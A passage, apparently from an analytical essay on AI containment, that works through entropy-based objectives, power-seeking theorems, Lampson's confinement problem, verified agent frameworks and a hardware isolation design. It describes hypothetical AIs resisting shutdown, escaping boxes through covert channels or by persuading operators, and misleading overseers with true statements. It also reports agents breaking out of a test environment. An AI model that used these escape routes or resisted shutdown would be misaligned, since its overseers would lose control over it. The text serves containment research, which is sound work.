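| Three actions, safe | 0.9 | 11.0 | 0.89 |
| Two actions, safe | 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.76 |
| Five actions, safe | 0.9 | 16.1 | 0.96 |
| Three actions, 5% risk of shutdown per step | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.79 |
| Three actions, safe | 0.99 | 109.9 | 0.99 |
| Three actions, safe | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0 |

A more restrictive box gives the agent more reason to leave, and so does a threat to shut it down inside the box. But if the box offered nine actions, as the outside does, any danger outside would be enough to keep the agent in.

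The last two rows may seem to conflict with the causal entropic simulations, in which short horizons kept a particle in and longer ones usually let it out. Here a far-sighted agent demands a much safer outside, while one with a discount of 0.5 will leave for almost certain death. Looking further ahead makes an agent more willing to take a long way out, but less willing to accept lasting danger outside. If the danger outside never ends, a far-sighted agent gives more weight to all the later steps at which it might die. If the only danger is in crossing the threshold, the discount makes no difference, and the agent does better by leaving whenever its chance of getting across is above one half. If the way out is a safe but narrow passage in which the agent can only walk forward, it gains nothing on the way. It will accept up to six such steps at a discount of 0.9, and up to 68 at 0.99.

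An agent that prefers the box may still leave it, because the best occupancy policy never rules out an available action. With action entropy only, the policy takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\gamma V}$, where $V$ is the expected value of the state the action leads to. Suppose the door is a fourth action and survival outside is 0.8 per step, well under the threshold. The outside then has a value of 7.8 and the box, with its extra action, about 11.2. The agent goes out with a probability of about 1.7 per cent at each step, so it leaves after about 60 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the differences in value are so much larger that the same agent would in practice never leave.

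### Options measured against a default

A small change to the formula removes the attraction of the outside. In place of the entropy of the agent's actions, the designer can use their entropy relative to a default policy $\pi_0$, which penalises the agent for departing from it. If the default chooses evenly among the actions available in each state, and $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ is their number, the score per step becomes

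$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=H(A\mid s)-\ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|$$

The highest possible score is zero, and the agent gets it in any state by choosing evenly among its available actions. It scores $\ln 3-\ln 3$ in the box, $\ln 9-\ln 9$ outside, and $\ln 1-\ln 1$ when dead, with one "action" left. The agent therefore no longer has any reason to prefer states with more actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues regarded this as a defect, since the agent then wanders at random and soon dies.

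It would also have advantages and drawbacks for containment. An agent with no preference about leaving follows its default, and a default that chooses with equal probability between leaving by a door and three other actions will leave one time in four. To keep the agent in, the designer would have to choose a default that stays in the box.

The result also depends on how the default is defined. If it is spread evenly over a fixed list of nine actions, including those unavailable in the present state, the formula subtracts $\ln 9$ in every state and the agent again prefers states with more actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues thought such a default hard to justify, but it shows that two nearly identical penalties can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an agent would leave a box. What counts as an action matters too. In their grid worlds an agent had fewer moves beside a wall, but a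 program that produces text has the same keyboard inside and outside its box, so an objective based only on the entropy of its keystrokes would give it no reason to leave a safe box.

This point is about objectives and is not evidence about trained models. Developers often train language models with a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but they combine it with rewards for doing tasks well. If leaving increased those rewards, the penalty would discourage leaving without removing the reason for it.

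### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, starts from nearly the opposite idea. An agent has a model of the observations it expects to make, and it acts so that they come true. For a living thing these include a normal body temperature and enough sugar in the blood. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy $G$, which at each time step is

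$$G_\pi=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H(P(o\mid s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

$P(o)$ gives the observations the agent prefers, and $Q(o\mid\pi)$ gives those it predicts if it follows policy $\pi$. Risk is the mismatch between them. Ambiguity is high where observations reveal little about what is going on.

Critics have long objected that an agent that avoids surprise should find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who wrote that to reduce surprise "you would stay in a dark room and never come out". He meant this as a reason to doubt the theory, but such behavior would help anyone who wants to keep an AI in a box.

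The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, most agents would be highly surprised to be shut in a dark room and would generally try to avoid it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that people don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, "although a bat might". Some defenders argue instead that agents leave because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* rejects this, because an agent that expects dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in seeking one out.

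The standard reply rescues the theory as an account of people and bats, but it also means the theory doesn't predict in general whether an agent will stay in a box. Suppose the box always gives quiet observations, while the outside gives quiet or busy ones with equal probability, and every observation shows the agent exactly what state it is in, so that ambiguity is zero. If the agent's preferences put 90 per cent on quiet, the risk is 0.11 in the box and 0.51 outside, so it stays. If they put 90 per cent on busy, the risk is 2.30 in the box and still 0.51 outside, so it leaves. It also leaves if its preferences are split evenly, because the risk is then 0.69 in the box and 0 outside. A designer who gives the agent even preferences therefore hasn't made it indifferent to the box, since such an agent does best when its observations are evenly spread.

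The even-handed agent leaves only because chance creates variety outside the box. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proved that, in a world without chance, an active inference agent that prefers all living states equally and avoids death behaves like one rewarded only for surviving, so a safe box with a food supply would suit it. They also found that a tiny extra preference for the food's location was enough to make the agent settle there.

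A designer could use this to build an agent that prefers its box, so it would have a reason to return if somebody took it out. But the agent would also have a reason to oppose changes to the box, including being moved to a different task or shut down, because the operator would be imposing observations it didn't expect.

### When the agent can't see everything

The four-room experiments gave the agents complete information, which was unfair to active inference because half of its objective is to reduce ambiguity. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) therefore tested all three objectives in a world that the agents could only partly see. Two food sources stood in opposite corners of a 5 by 5 grid. Food appeared and disappeared at random, and an agent could tell whether a source had any only by standing on it. Elsewhere it had to rely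 on a belief, which was its estimate of the probability that the source had food, updated as time passed.

The occupancy agent travelled between the two sources. The active inference agent settled near one of them, where it found both food and reliable observations. The empowerment agent also stayed near one, but we can infer less about its objective from this, because it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away. A longer horizon would have taken much more computing power.

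Mylonas and Moreno-Bote found that adding randomness to the active inference agent's choices made it roam more but shortened its life. At the setting where its lifespan came closest to the occupancy agent's, it crossed between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, while the occupancy agent crossed 13.3 times. A difference in randomness alone therefore doesn't explain the difference in roaming.

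The occupancy agent still went to the far corner when the corner's state was hidden. But the agents knew that the corner existed and how food came and went there, so the experiment doesn't cover an agent that doesn't know its box has an outside. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expected that active inference agents would explore widely in a richer world with uncertainty spread over many places. Their active inference agent stayed at home partly because there was nothing to find out anywhere except at the food sources.

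### One principle behind all of them?

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argued that all three theories describe an agent that seeks variety under a constraint. In empowerment, the constraint is that the agent must control the variety, and in active inference, it is that observations must fit the agent's model. Causal entropic forces correspond to a generalised form of empowerment in which the agent acts only at the first step.

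Kiefer argued that maximum occupancy relies on a hidden constraint. In the experiments, death is a state in which nothing further happens, so its entropy is zero and the agent avoids it. But a real body decays after death and mixes with its surroundings, which raises entropy. Kiefer concluded that death should attract an occupancy maximiser unless somebody has first drawn a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. If only action entropy counts, decay adds nothing, because a corpse takes no actions. But this supports Kiefer's argument, since the designer has then already separated the agent's actions from everything else that happens.

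Shutdown fits the experiments better than biological death does, because a program that isn't running takes no actions and doesn't turn into anything more varied. An AI's incentive to get out of a box still depends on whose actions its objective counts. If it counted the actions of every copy of the AI, sending a copy out would raise the AI's score even if the original never left.

Wissner-Gross's prediction would be better supported if this shared principle also governed every sufficiently intelligent agent. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) made an argument of this kind about AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world it might be in, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI is a version that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching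 through all possible plans.

Their argument uses variational empowerment $\mathcal{E}_\phi$, an estimate that can't exceed the true empowerment $\mathcal{I}$. Leaving out the sum over time steps, they related the two by

$$\mathcal{E}_\phi=\mathcal{I}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\zeta)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\zeta$ is Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behaviour. As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$, the last term shrinks to zero, and $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ rises to its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi concluded that a universal AI maximises empowerment, and that it would seek power both for its own sake and for the rewards it brings.

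The conclusion is stronger than the equation supports. When the last term reaches zero, the estimate equals the agent's actual empowerment, but that empowerment needn't have grown. To show that the agent seeks power, the paper would have to show that it moves to states where $\mathcal{I}$ is larger. For this, the paper relies instead on the observation that earning reward often requires control.

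Their other main result is evidence against an intrinsic drive. They say Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, which pursues only reward. Suppose an agent gets a steady reward as long as it stays in a box, and nothing outside. Once AIXI knows this, it will stay, however much more it could control outside, and Self-AIXI must eventually get as much reward. Hayashi and Takahashi say their results are mainly conceptual and assume unlimited computing power. Even granting that assumption, the results don't establish that a universal AI would leave a box that gave it the most reward it could get. Theorems about reward maximisers more directly address the separate question of how often ordinary rewards make power useful.

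### What makes an objective resist a box

An agent has a reason to leave its box if its objective rewards the number or variety of its options in absolute terms, and the outside offers more options of the kind it counts. Measuring options against a default removes this reason, and preferences that the box already satisfies can remove it too. Rewarding controllable options makes a chaotic or unfamiliar outside less attractive, whereas rewarding randomness can make it more attractive. An agent that gains from having options, rather than from using them, may be content to stay in the box while it is free to leave, but it would probably object to losing that freedom.

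Agents driven by empowerment, absolute occupancy or active inference might all stay quietly in a comfortable box and still resist being switched off. Under empowerment and absolute occupancy, shutdown scores zero, which is the worst possible outcome. In the active inference experiments, the researchers got much the same effect by giving death a low preference. A designer could in principle give an active inference agent preferences that lead it to expect shutdown and not avoid it, but the formulas for empowerment and absolute occupancy don't allow that.

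## Whether agents with ordinary goals would resist confinement

An agent that doesn't value freedom for its own sake may still want it as a means to something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Their thesis, called instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with quite different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and acquiring resources, information and better reasoning. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these are ways of gaining or keeping power.

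Suppose an AI's only goal is to design a better battery. In its box it has a fixed amount of computing power, some data from its operators, and a text channel to them. Outside, it could rent more computers and order laboratory tests. It could also leave copies of itself in several places, so that its operators could no longer end the project by switching it off or changing its goal. Even an AI that doesn't mind being in a box would have a reason to leave if it concluded that leaving would probably lead to a better battery.

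"Almost any goal" is vague, though. There are infinitely many possible goals, so anyone who claims that most of them would give an agent a reason to leave needs a way to count them.

### Counting goals by shuffling rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as it can. Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and shuffled the rewards.

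In a simple example, an agent can stay in a box, which offers one lasting outcome, or leave permanently and choose one of three others. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the outcome in which it ends up matters. One of the four outcomes is worth 10 to the agent, and the others are worth 7, 4 and 1.

1. List every way of assigning the four numbers to the four outcomes. There are 24.
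2. In each assignment, find the 10. If it is inside, the agent does best to stay. Otherwise it does best to leave.
3. Take any assignment in which the agent stays, and swap the inside reward with the reward of one particular outside outcome. The 10 is now outside, so the agent leaves. Two different "stay" assignments never turn into the same "leave" assignment, so at least as many assignments must favour leaving as staying.
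4. Repeat the swap with each of the other two outside outcomes. Every "stay" assignment now has three "leave" assignments to match it.

So 6 assignments favour staying and 18 favour leaving, which is 75 per cent. Any four different numbers give the same split.

Turner and colleagues proved the result of step 3 for much more complicated environments. Their main condition is that the options after leaving contain a copy of the options after staying, meaning that the states can be relabelled so that everything the agent can do after staying matches something it can do after leaving. If so, at least as many shuffles favour leaving as staying, whatever reward function one starts with. The three-to-one ratio of step 4 comes from a later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, in which Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved that if the larger set of options contains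 $n$ copies of the smaller one, at least $n$ times as many shuffles favour the larger set.

The 2019 paper also defines power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent with reward function $R$ can expect from state $s$ onwards, with discount $\gamma$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 0.5 in the box, the average of a single draw, and 0.75 just outside the door, the average of the highest of three draws.

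Shutdown is like the smallest possible box, a single state the agent can never leave, so the same count applies. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Their proofs cover only optimal agents that can see the whole of a finite environment, but they expected the main conclusions to hold more widely.

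### When leaving has a price

So far the door has been free to use. Now suppose that leaving lowers the value of whatever the agent finds outside by an amount $c$, and that all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With one outcome inside and $n$ outside, the share of reward assignments that favour leaving is

$$P(\text{leave})=\frac{n}{n+1}-c+\frac{c^{\,n+1}}{n+1}$$

| Outcomes outside | Free exit | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.25 | Cost 0.5 |
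|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 65% | 50% | 27% |
| 10 | 91% | 81% | 66% | 41% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% | 74% | 49% |

With three outcomes outside and a cost of 0.5, leaving is the better choice in only about 27 per cent of assignments. Adding more outcomes never brings the share up to half. No outside outcome can be worth more than 1, or 0.5 after subtracting the cost, so the half of agents that value the inside outcome at more than 0.5 will always stay.

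A loss of 0.5 is large, however, because it is half the distance between the worst and best possible lasting outcomes. A patient agent loses much less than this from a brief effort. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 0.5 at a single step is equivalent to losing 0.005 at every step, and the share that favours leaving returns to almost 75 per cent. A one-off loss makes no difference to an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. A lock that takes a lot of work to pick will therefore deter an impatient agent more than a patient one.

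Patience doesn't reduce the risk of permanent failure in the same way. Suppose an escape attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and otherwise the operators shut the agent down, which it values at 0. If there are $n$ possible outcomes outside, the share of goals that favour trying is $q\,n/(n+1)$. With an even chance of success, that share is 37.5 per cent for three outcomes and stays below half for any number. So a barrier that probably holds, backed by operators who would notice an attempt, also weakens the motive to try.

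### How far power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defended the thesis in a more general setting, using decision trees instead of endless streams of reward. He imagined a "random agent", whose preferences come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no set of preferences, and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. The distribution represents the beliefs of someone who knows nothing about what an agent wants except that it wants something.

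If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, as a door it can use in both directions does, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to take it. If the option also improves the agent's chances whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to take it, and will give up at least a little to get it. Tarsney argued that survival, free information and all-purpose resources such as money come close to meeting one of these conditions. For example, an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, so being destroyed offers it nothing it couldn't get by surviving.

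Few real choices are so one-sided, because taking one option usually closes off something the other offered. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to take. His proof can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. Suppose that inside the box the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Outside, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome can be sure of a good result inside, but has only a 5/6 chance outside, so it stays. An agent that wants just one outcome has a 1/3 chance of it inside and a 1/2 chance outside, so it leaves. There is therefore no general answer to whether an agent has more power inside the box or outside it.

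The same difference affects the 75 per cent figure. If the agent dislikes only one of the four outcomes and is equally happy with the rest, it has a reason to leave only when the bad outcome is inside, which happens in 25 per cent of assignments, and in even fewer if there are more outcomes outside. If the agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it leaves in 75 per cent of assignments even if leaving reduces its reward by 0.5. The 27 per cent figure therefore depends on spreading the rewards evenly between 0 and 1.

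Tarsney's results predict more for an agent with a real chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He thought most agents would find it tempting unless they already had very good prospects or would lose a great deal by trying. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for such power and pursuing it is risky, he thought instrumental convergence might be of relatively little use in predicting what an AI will do. An AI whose best hope is to hide from its operators on a rented server is in this second situation.

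The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar point in his 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, using an example of Bostrom's. Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. Carlsmith compared it with a person who wants to spend the coming week with their family and also make one paperclip. If taking over the world meant a month away from home, this person would stay and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. Carlsmith thought the classic argument relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways.

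### Useful to an agent, and pursued by it

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- **Goal realisation:** some things would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose power permanently and catastrophically.

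Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, the battery designer might find the outside world useful but still not leave if it also cared about having permission.

Thorstad was writing about existential risk, where the argument depends on the catastrophic claim. He objected that Turner and colleagues had mainly argued that agents would resist shutdown, which is far from showing that they would disempower humanity. That objection matters less for containment, which would fail even if an AI left its box only to run a few battery tests and harmed nobody. The relevant claim here is goal pursuit, and two of Thorstad's objections bear on it.

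One of Thorstad's examples is Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. The agent can move freely between these states, but can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Dreamland is in effect a large box. By the same count, a box with nine outcomes inside and three outside would keep 75 per cent of agents in, so operators could solve much of the problem by adding more outcomes inside. One might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the outcomes inside are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad had some sympathy with this reply, but it also undermines the original count, which treats every outcome as equally likely to be the best.

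As with the books in the corridor, the answer depends on which differences we include. A defender of the theorem could say that we should include only differences that are relevant to some plausible goal, and that the outside world has far more of those than a room full of sheep to count. That seems right, but it requires a judgement about which goals are plausible, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

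Thorstad's other objection is that the behaviour of an agent with shuffled rewards tells us little about how the actual agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list means that most ways of shuffling the values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Carlsmith cited a similar point from Ben Garfinkel, that most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. Engineers choose how the parts are arranged, and developers likewise at least try to choose an AI's goals.

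### Answers to Thorstad

Turner and Tadepalli had already given part of an answer. They dropped the assumption that agents are optimal and asked whether a training method is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as the rewards, can change which kind of outcome the trained agent brings about. One of their examples is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts in a room with a key and a sword lies a few rooms away. Suppose a training method explores well enough to find both, and produces an agent that stays in the first room because the key is worth more. Swapping the two values will produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. DQN, an older training method, explores too poorly to get an agent out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will make the agent leave.

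On this view, the shuffled goals are ones that the same method could have produced with different rewards. Developers want methods that can train agents for many tasks, so Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better methods will be more retargetable. This answers part of Thorstad's objection by showing how a capable training method could produce an agent that leaves, but it doesn't show that the rewards developers choose would produce one. Turner and Tadepalli also listed cases in which their results give no cause for concern, such as an AI whose goals agree with human interests or one whose decisions can't be redirected.

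Turner later became more critical of his own theorem. In May 2023 he added a note to an earlier post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". His reason was that the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. Rewards change a system's behaviour as it learns, but the finished system needn't have reward as its goal. If it doesn't, counting reward functions isn't the same as counting the goals that trained systems will have.

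Tarsney's paper is partly a response to an earlier version of the critique, which Thorstad set out in 2024 in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney agreed that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof, and offered his own results to fill the gap. They don't depend on the kind of reward that Turner and colleagues assumed. But Tarsney said he had given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't discuss Tarsney's results. The two disagree less than it first appears, because Tarsney described what to expect if we know nothing about an agent's goals, while Thorstad argued that we will know a good deal about those goals, or at least have a good deal of influence over them.

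Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who had argued that AI might destroy humanity, replied to another critic who, much like Thorstad, objected that AIs might not want power enough to cause a catastrophe. They sympathised with the objection and accepted that the strength of the argument for catastrophe is still under investigation. But they added that this argument becomes stronger if people treat AIs badly, for example by constantly destroying and replacing them and frustrating most of their goals. A small change to the earlier calculation shows how this might apply to a box. If the box is so harsh that no agent values staying at more than 0.5, the share of agents that favour leaving despite a penalty of 0.5 doubles, from 27 to 53 per cent.

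One reply to the bank example draws on Carlsmith, who called scruples of this kind inhibitions and described the worry that a very capable AI will find a plan that respects the letter of each one. For instance, an AI with an inhibition against lying might mislead its operators using only true statements. This reply applies only if the AI has many routes to choose from. If a box has one exit, and taking it plainly violates an inhibition, the AI has to weigh the inhibition against whatever it would gain.

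Much therefore depends on how well developers can shape a system's goals, which Carlsmith called "a notably open empirical question". Thorstad thought that systems trained on a vast range of human writing would be unlikely to end up with wildly wrong goals. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. But a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it could escape, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

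The 75 per cent figure is better treated as a warning that operators who don't know what their system wants have no good reason to assume it wants something the box provides. Thorstad is right that the figure is not the probability that any particular AI will try to leave.

### Goals that give no reason to leave

An agent has no instrumental reason to leave confinement if it can achieve its goal completely inside. For example, a system that wants to check a proof with the computer it already has gains nothing from a second computer. But this condition is demanding. The goal must not reward ever greater certainty, as Bostrom's paperclip task did, and the agent must not expect its operators to interrupt it before it finishes, because then it would have a reason to get out of their reach.

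An AI whose goal ends soon also has little reason to leave. Carlsmith's example is an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes and can't take over the world in that time. But a time limit short enough to keep one system in its box may give a faster system enough time to gain from escaping.

Finally, an agent may count the act of leaving as a loss. If that loss is 1 in the formula above, the share that favours leaving falls to zero, however many outcomes there are outside. Tarsney acknowledged that an aversion to seeking power could outweigh the usefulness of power. He added that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect this aversion than an attraction to power, but a designer who trained the aversion in would know more. Leaving is also hard to define. An AI averse to moving its own program might still persuade an operator to copy it, or write a second program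 that does its work outside.

An agent could have any of these goals at any level of intelligence. If someone can build a system that really has such a goal, it would be a counterexample to the prediction that every intelligent system will resist being boxed. Several safety designs are attempts to build one.

### Compared with the entropic claim

A maximiser of causal path entropy has more reason to leave its box with every extra future it can foresee outside. An agent with an ordinary goal, by contrast, cares only about the best outcome it can get. It would stay inside even if a thousand new outcomes appeared outside, as long as all of them were worse than the one inside. If it were outside and its best outcome was inside, it would go back in, and it might even lock people out to keep them from interfering.

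The instrumental argument is weaker in principle than Wissner-Gross's, because it supports only a tendency across many goals, with exceptions that we can describe in advance. But it applies to many more systems. Hardly anyone builds machines to maximise causal path entropy, while companies want AI systems that can plan and carry out long tasks in the world. Any such system could have an instrumental reason to leave confinement, under the same conditions as an entropy maximiser. To predict whether it would leave, its operators would also need to know its goals.

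## What technical containment can guarantee whatever the system wants

A barrier that holds against every action an AI could take holds whatever the AI wants, so its strength doesn't depend on whether Wissner-Gross was right about intelligence. But the guarantee covers only the routes the builders identified and closed, and a useful box has to leave at least one open.

### Lampson's confinement problem

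Lampson (1973) worked on a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, decades before anyone proposed boxing an AI. He imagined a customer who has to give private data to someone else's program for it to do its job, and who wants to be sure the program can't pass the data to its owner. Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, so his method couldn't rely on the program being honest. He accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement, as long as none of them could leak the data.

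He sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and other places where a program can leave information for somebody to collect later. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, whose amount could carry a message. Covert channels are things nobody intended for communication, such as the load the program puts on the machine, which other programs can detect as a change in speed.

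Forbidding the confined program to call any other program closes all of them. Lampson called this total isolation and thought it quite impractical, because a program needs the operating system even to read a file. He therefore allowed calls to other programs if the customer trusted or confined each one. Nobody can confine the core of the operating system, so the customer has to trust it. It belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must work as assumed for a security guarantee to hold.

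Lampson proposed that the customer should decide in advance what goes into legitimate and covert channels. The customer and the owner can agree on the bill beforehand, and the operating system can slow the program down or add dummy work until its load matches the specification. This may use a lot of computing resources, and Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

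A tight limit on a covert channel's capacity would stop an AI from sending itself out, but not from sending a short note to somebody who was waiting for one. Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If each takes up eight bits, copying the model out at one bit per second would take about 100,000 years. A message of 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, would take 17 minutes.

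All of Lampson's leaks need a receiver outside. In his case, the receiver was the program's dishonest owner, and a boxed AI may have no such accomplice. But an AI can also do harm through an output that reaches only its intended recipient. Lampson mentioned this danger and set it aside. He wrote that a confined program might do its job badly and that there seemed to be no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, but that the customer would at least have the wrong results as evidence. Operators who use an AI because it knows more than they do may not recognise a wrong result.

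Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, because it could otherwise collect data in one call and release it in another. AI agents that keep notes between sessions break this rule, and their operators would have to wipe the notes or treat them as another channel.

Applied to AI, Lampson's approach gives four kinds of channel that a box must govern:

- **Intended outputs:** the answers, files and commands that the operators want from the system.
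- **Networks:** connections to other machines, including those that the system needs for its work.
- **Side effects of hardware:** timing, processor load, and anything else about the running machine that something outside can observe.
- **People:** everyone who reads the output, maintains the equipment or can change the rules.

Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Mathematical proof has since become a practical tool for verifying software, but a proof can cover only the channels included in its model of the system.

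### Proving that the software layer holds

An AI agent acts through an agentic framework, which is ordinary software that interprets the model's output as an action, such as reading a file, and carries it out. Nobody can yet prove how a large AI model will behave, but programmers have long been able to prove properties of ordinary software. Moon and Varshney therefore proved that the framework permits only allowed effects, without trying to prove anything about the model.

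Containment verification represents the AI as a procedure with no contents. The proof checker, a program called Dafny, is given only the assumption that the procedure will return an action from a fixed list of types, so the proof must hold for any action of those types at any time. It therefore covers an AI that is malicious, broken or acting at random, as well as one far more capable than any that exists.

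Their theorem has two conditions. First, an abstract model of the framework must produce only events that the safety policy allows, whatever actions arrive and in whatever order. Second, every step of the framework's actual design must match a step of the abstract model in a way that preserves the policy. If both hold, no sequence of actions can make the framework produce a forbidden event. When the AI asks for something forbidden, the framework produces an event with no effect.

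The proof shows that the framework starts in a safe state, and that from any safe state every possible action leads to an allowed event and another safe state. The framework therefore stays safe however long it runs. Testing can't establish this, because there are too many possible sequences of actions. Four kinds of action over 50 steps already give about $10^{30}$ sequences, before counting the different files or tools that each action could name.

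Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy let the agent read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

Using AI to help build a barrier against AI is only partly circular, because the Dafny verifier rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it. However, Dafny accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. In one of Moon and Varshney's experiments, the template for the safety rules didn't quite fit the program, and a language model that could see the code left the relevant field empty. The safety rule was then true only because it applied to nothing. The result passed Dafny and three extra checks that they had added to catch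 poor specifications. The model didn't make this mistake when they hid the code from it while it wrote the safety rules.

Even a well-written policy protects against an action only if the action goes through the framework, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can reach a file or a network connection by some other path, the theorem doesn't apply to actions it takes that way.

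The theorem also depends on a trusted base, the parts that must be assumed to work correctly. These include the policy, the claim that events in the model correspond to real effects, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's choices to the framework. They also include the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware, which the proof doesn't cover. Moon and Varshney mention a security flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They recommend running a verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox, so that each can limit the damage if the other fails.

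The strength of the guarantee depends on the list of allowed actions. If an agent can only read files from one folder, a proof that it does nothing else is a strong result. If it can run any command, the proof rules out little, because a command can do almost anything. Developers often give agents this ability because it makes them much more useful, so they face a milder form of the trade-off that made Lampson's total isolation impractical. The method also doesn't address what an output means. A policy may let an agent send messages only to approved addresses, but it can't stop the messages from containing lies.

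### Isolation in the hardware

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a design for some of the layers that containment verification assumes are correct. A hypervisor is software that lets other programs use a computer while controlling what they can reach. On an ordinary chip, the hypervisor and the program it controls may share parts of the processor, and traces left there by one can reveal information to the other. Mickens and colleagues wanted to prevent an AI from learning how its box works, so their design physically separates the hypervisor from the AI.

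In Guillotine, the AI runs on its own processor cores with its own memory, and those cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor's cores can pause the AI, read and change its memory, or cut its power. To use a device, the AI must leave a request in a shared area of memory. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself. The AI also can't add new executable code while it is running, which Mickens and colleagues intended as an obstacle to self-improvement.

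The design has six levels of isolation. At the standard level, the AI works normally through the hypervisor. On probation, it has fewer inputs or outputs, or the hypervisor records more of what it does. At the severed level, it loses all its connections but stays switched on so investigators can study it. The offline level cuts the power and disconnects the cables. The fifth level destroys the cables, and the sixth destroys the whole installation, for example by fire or flooding.

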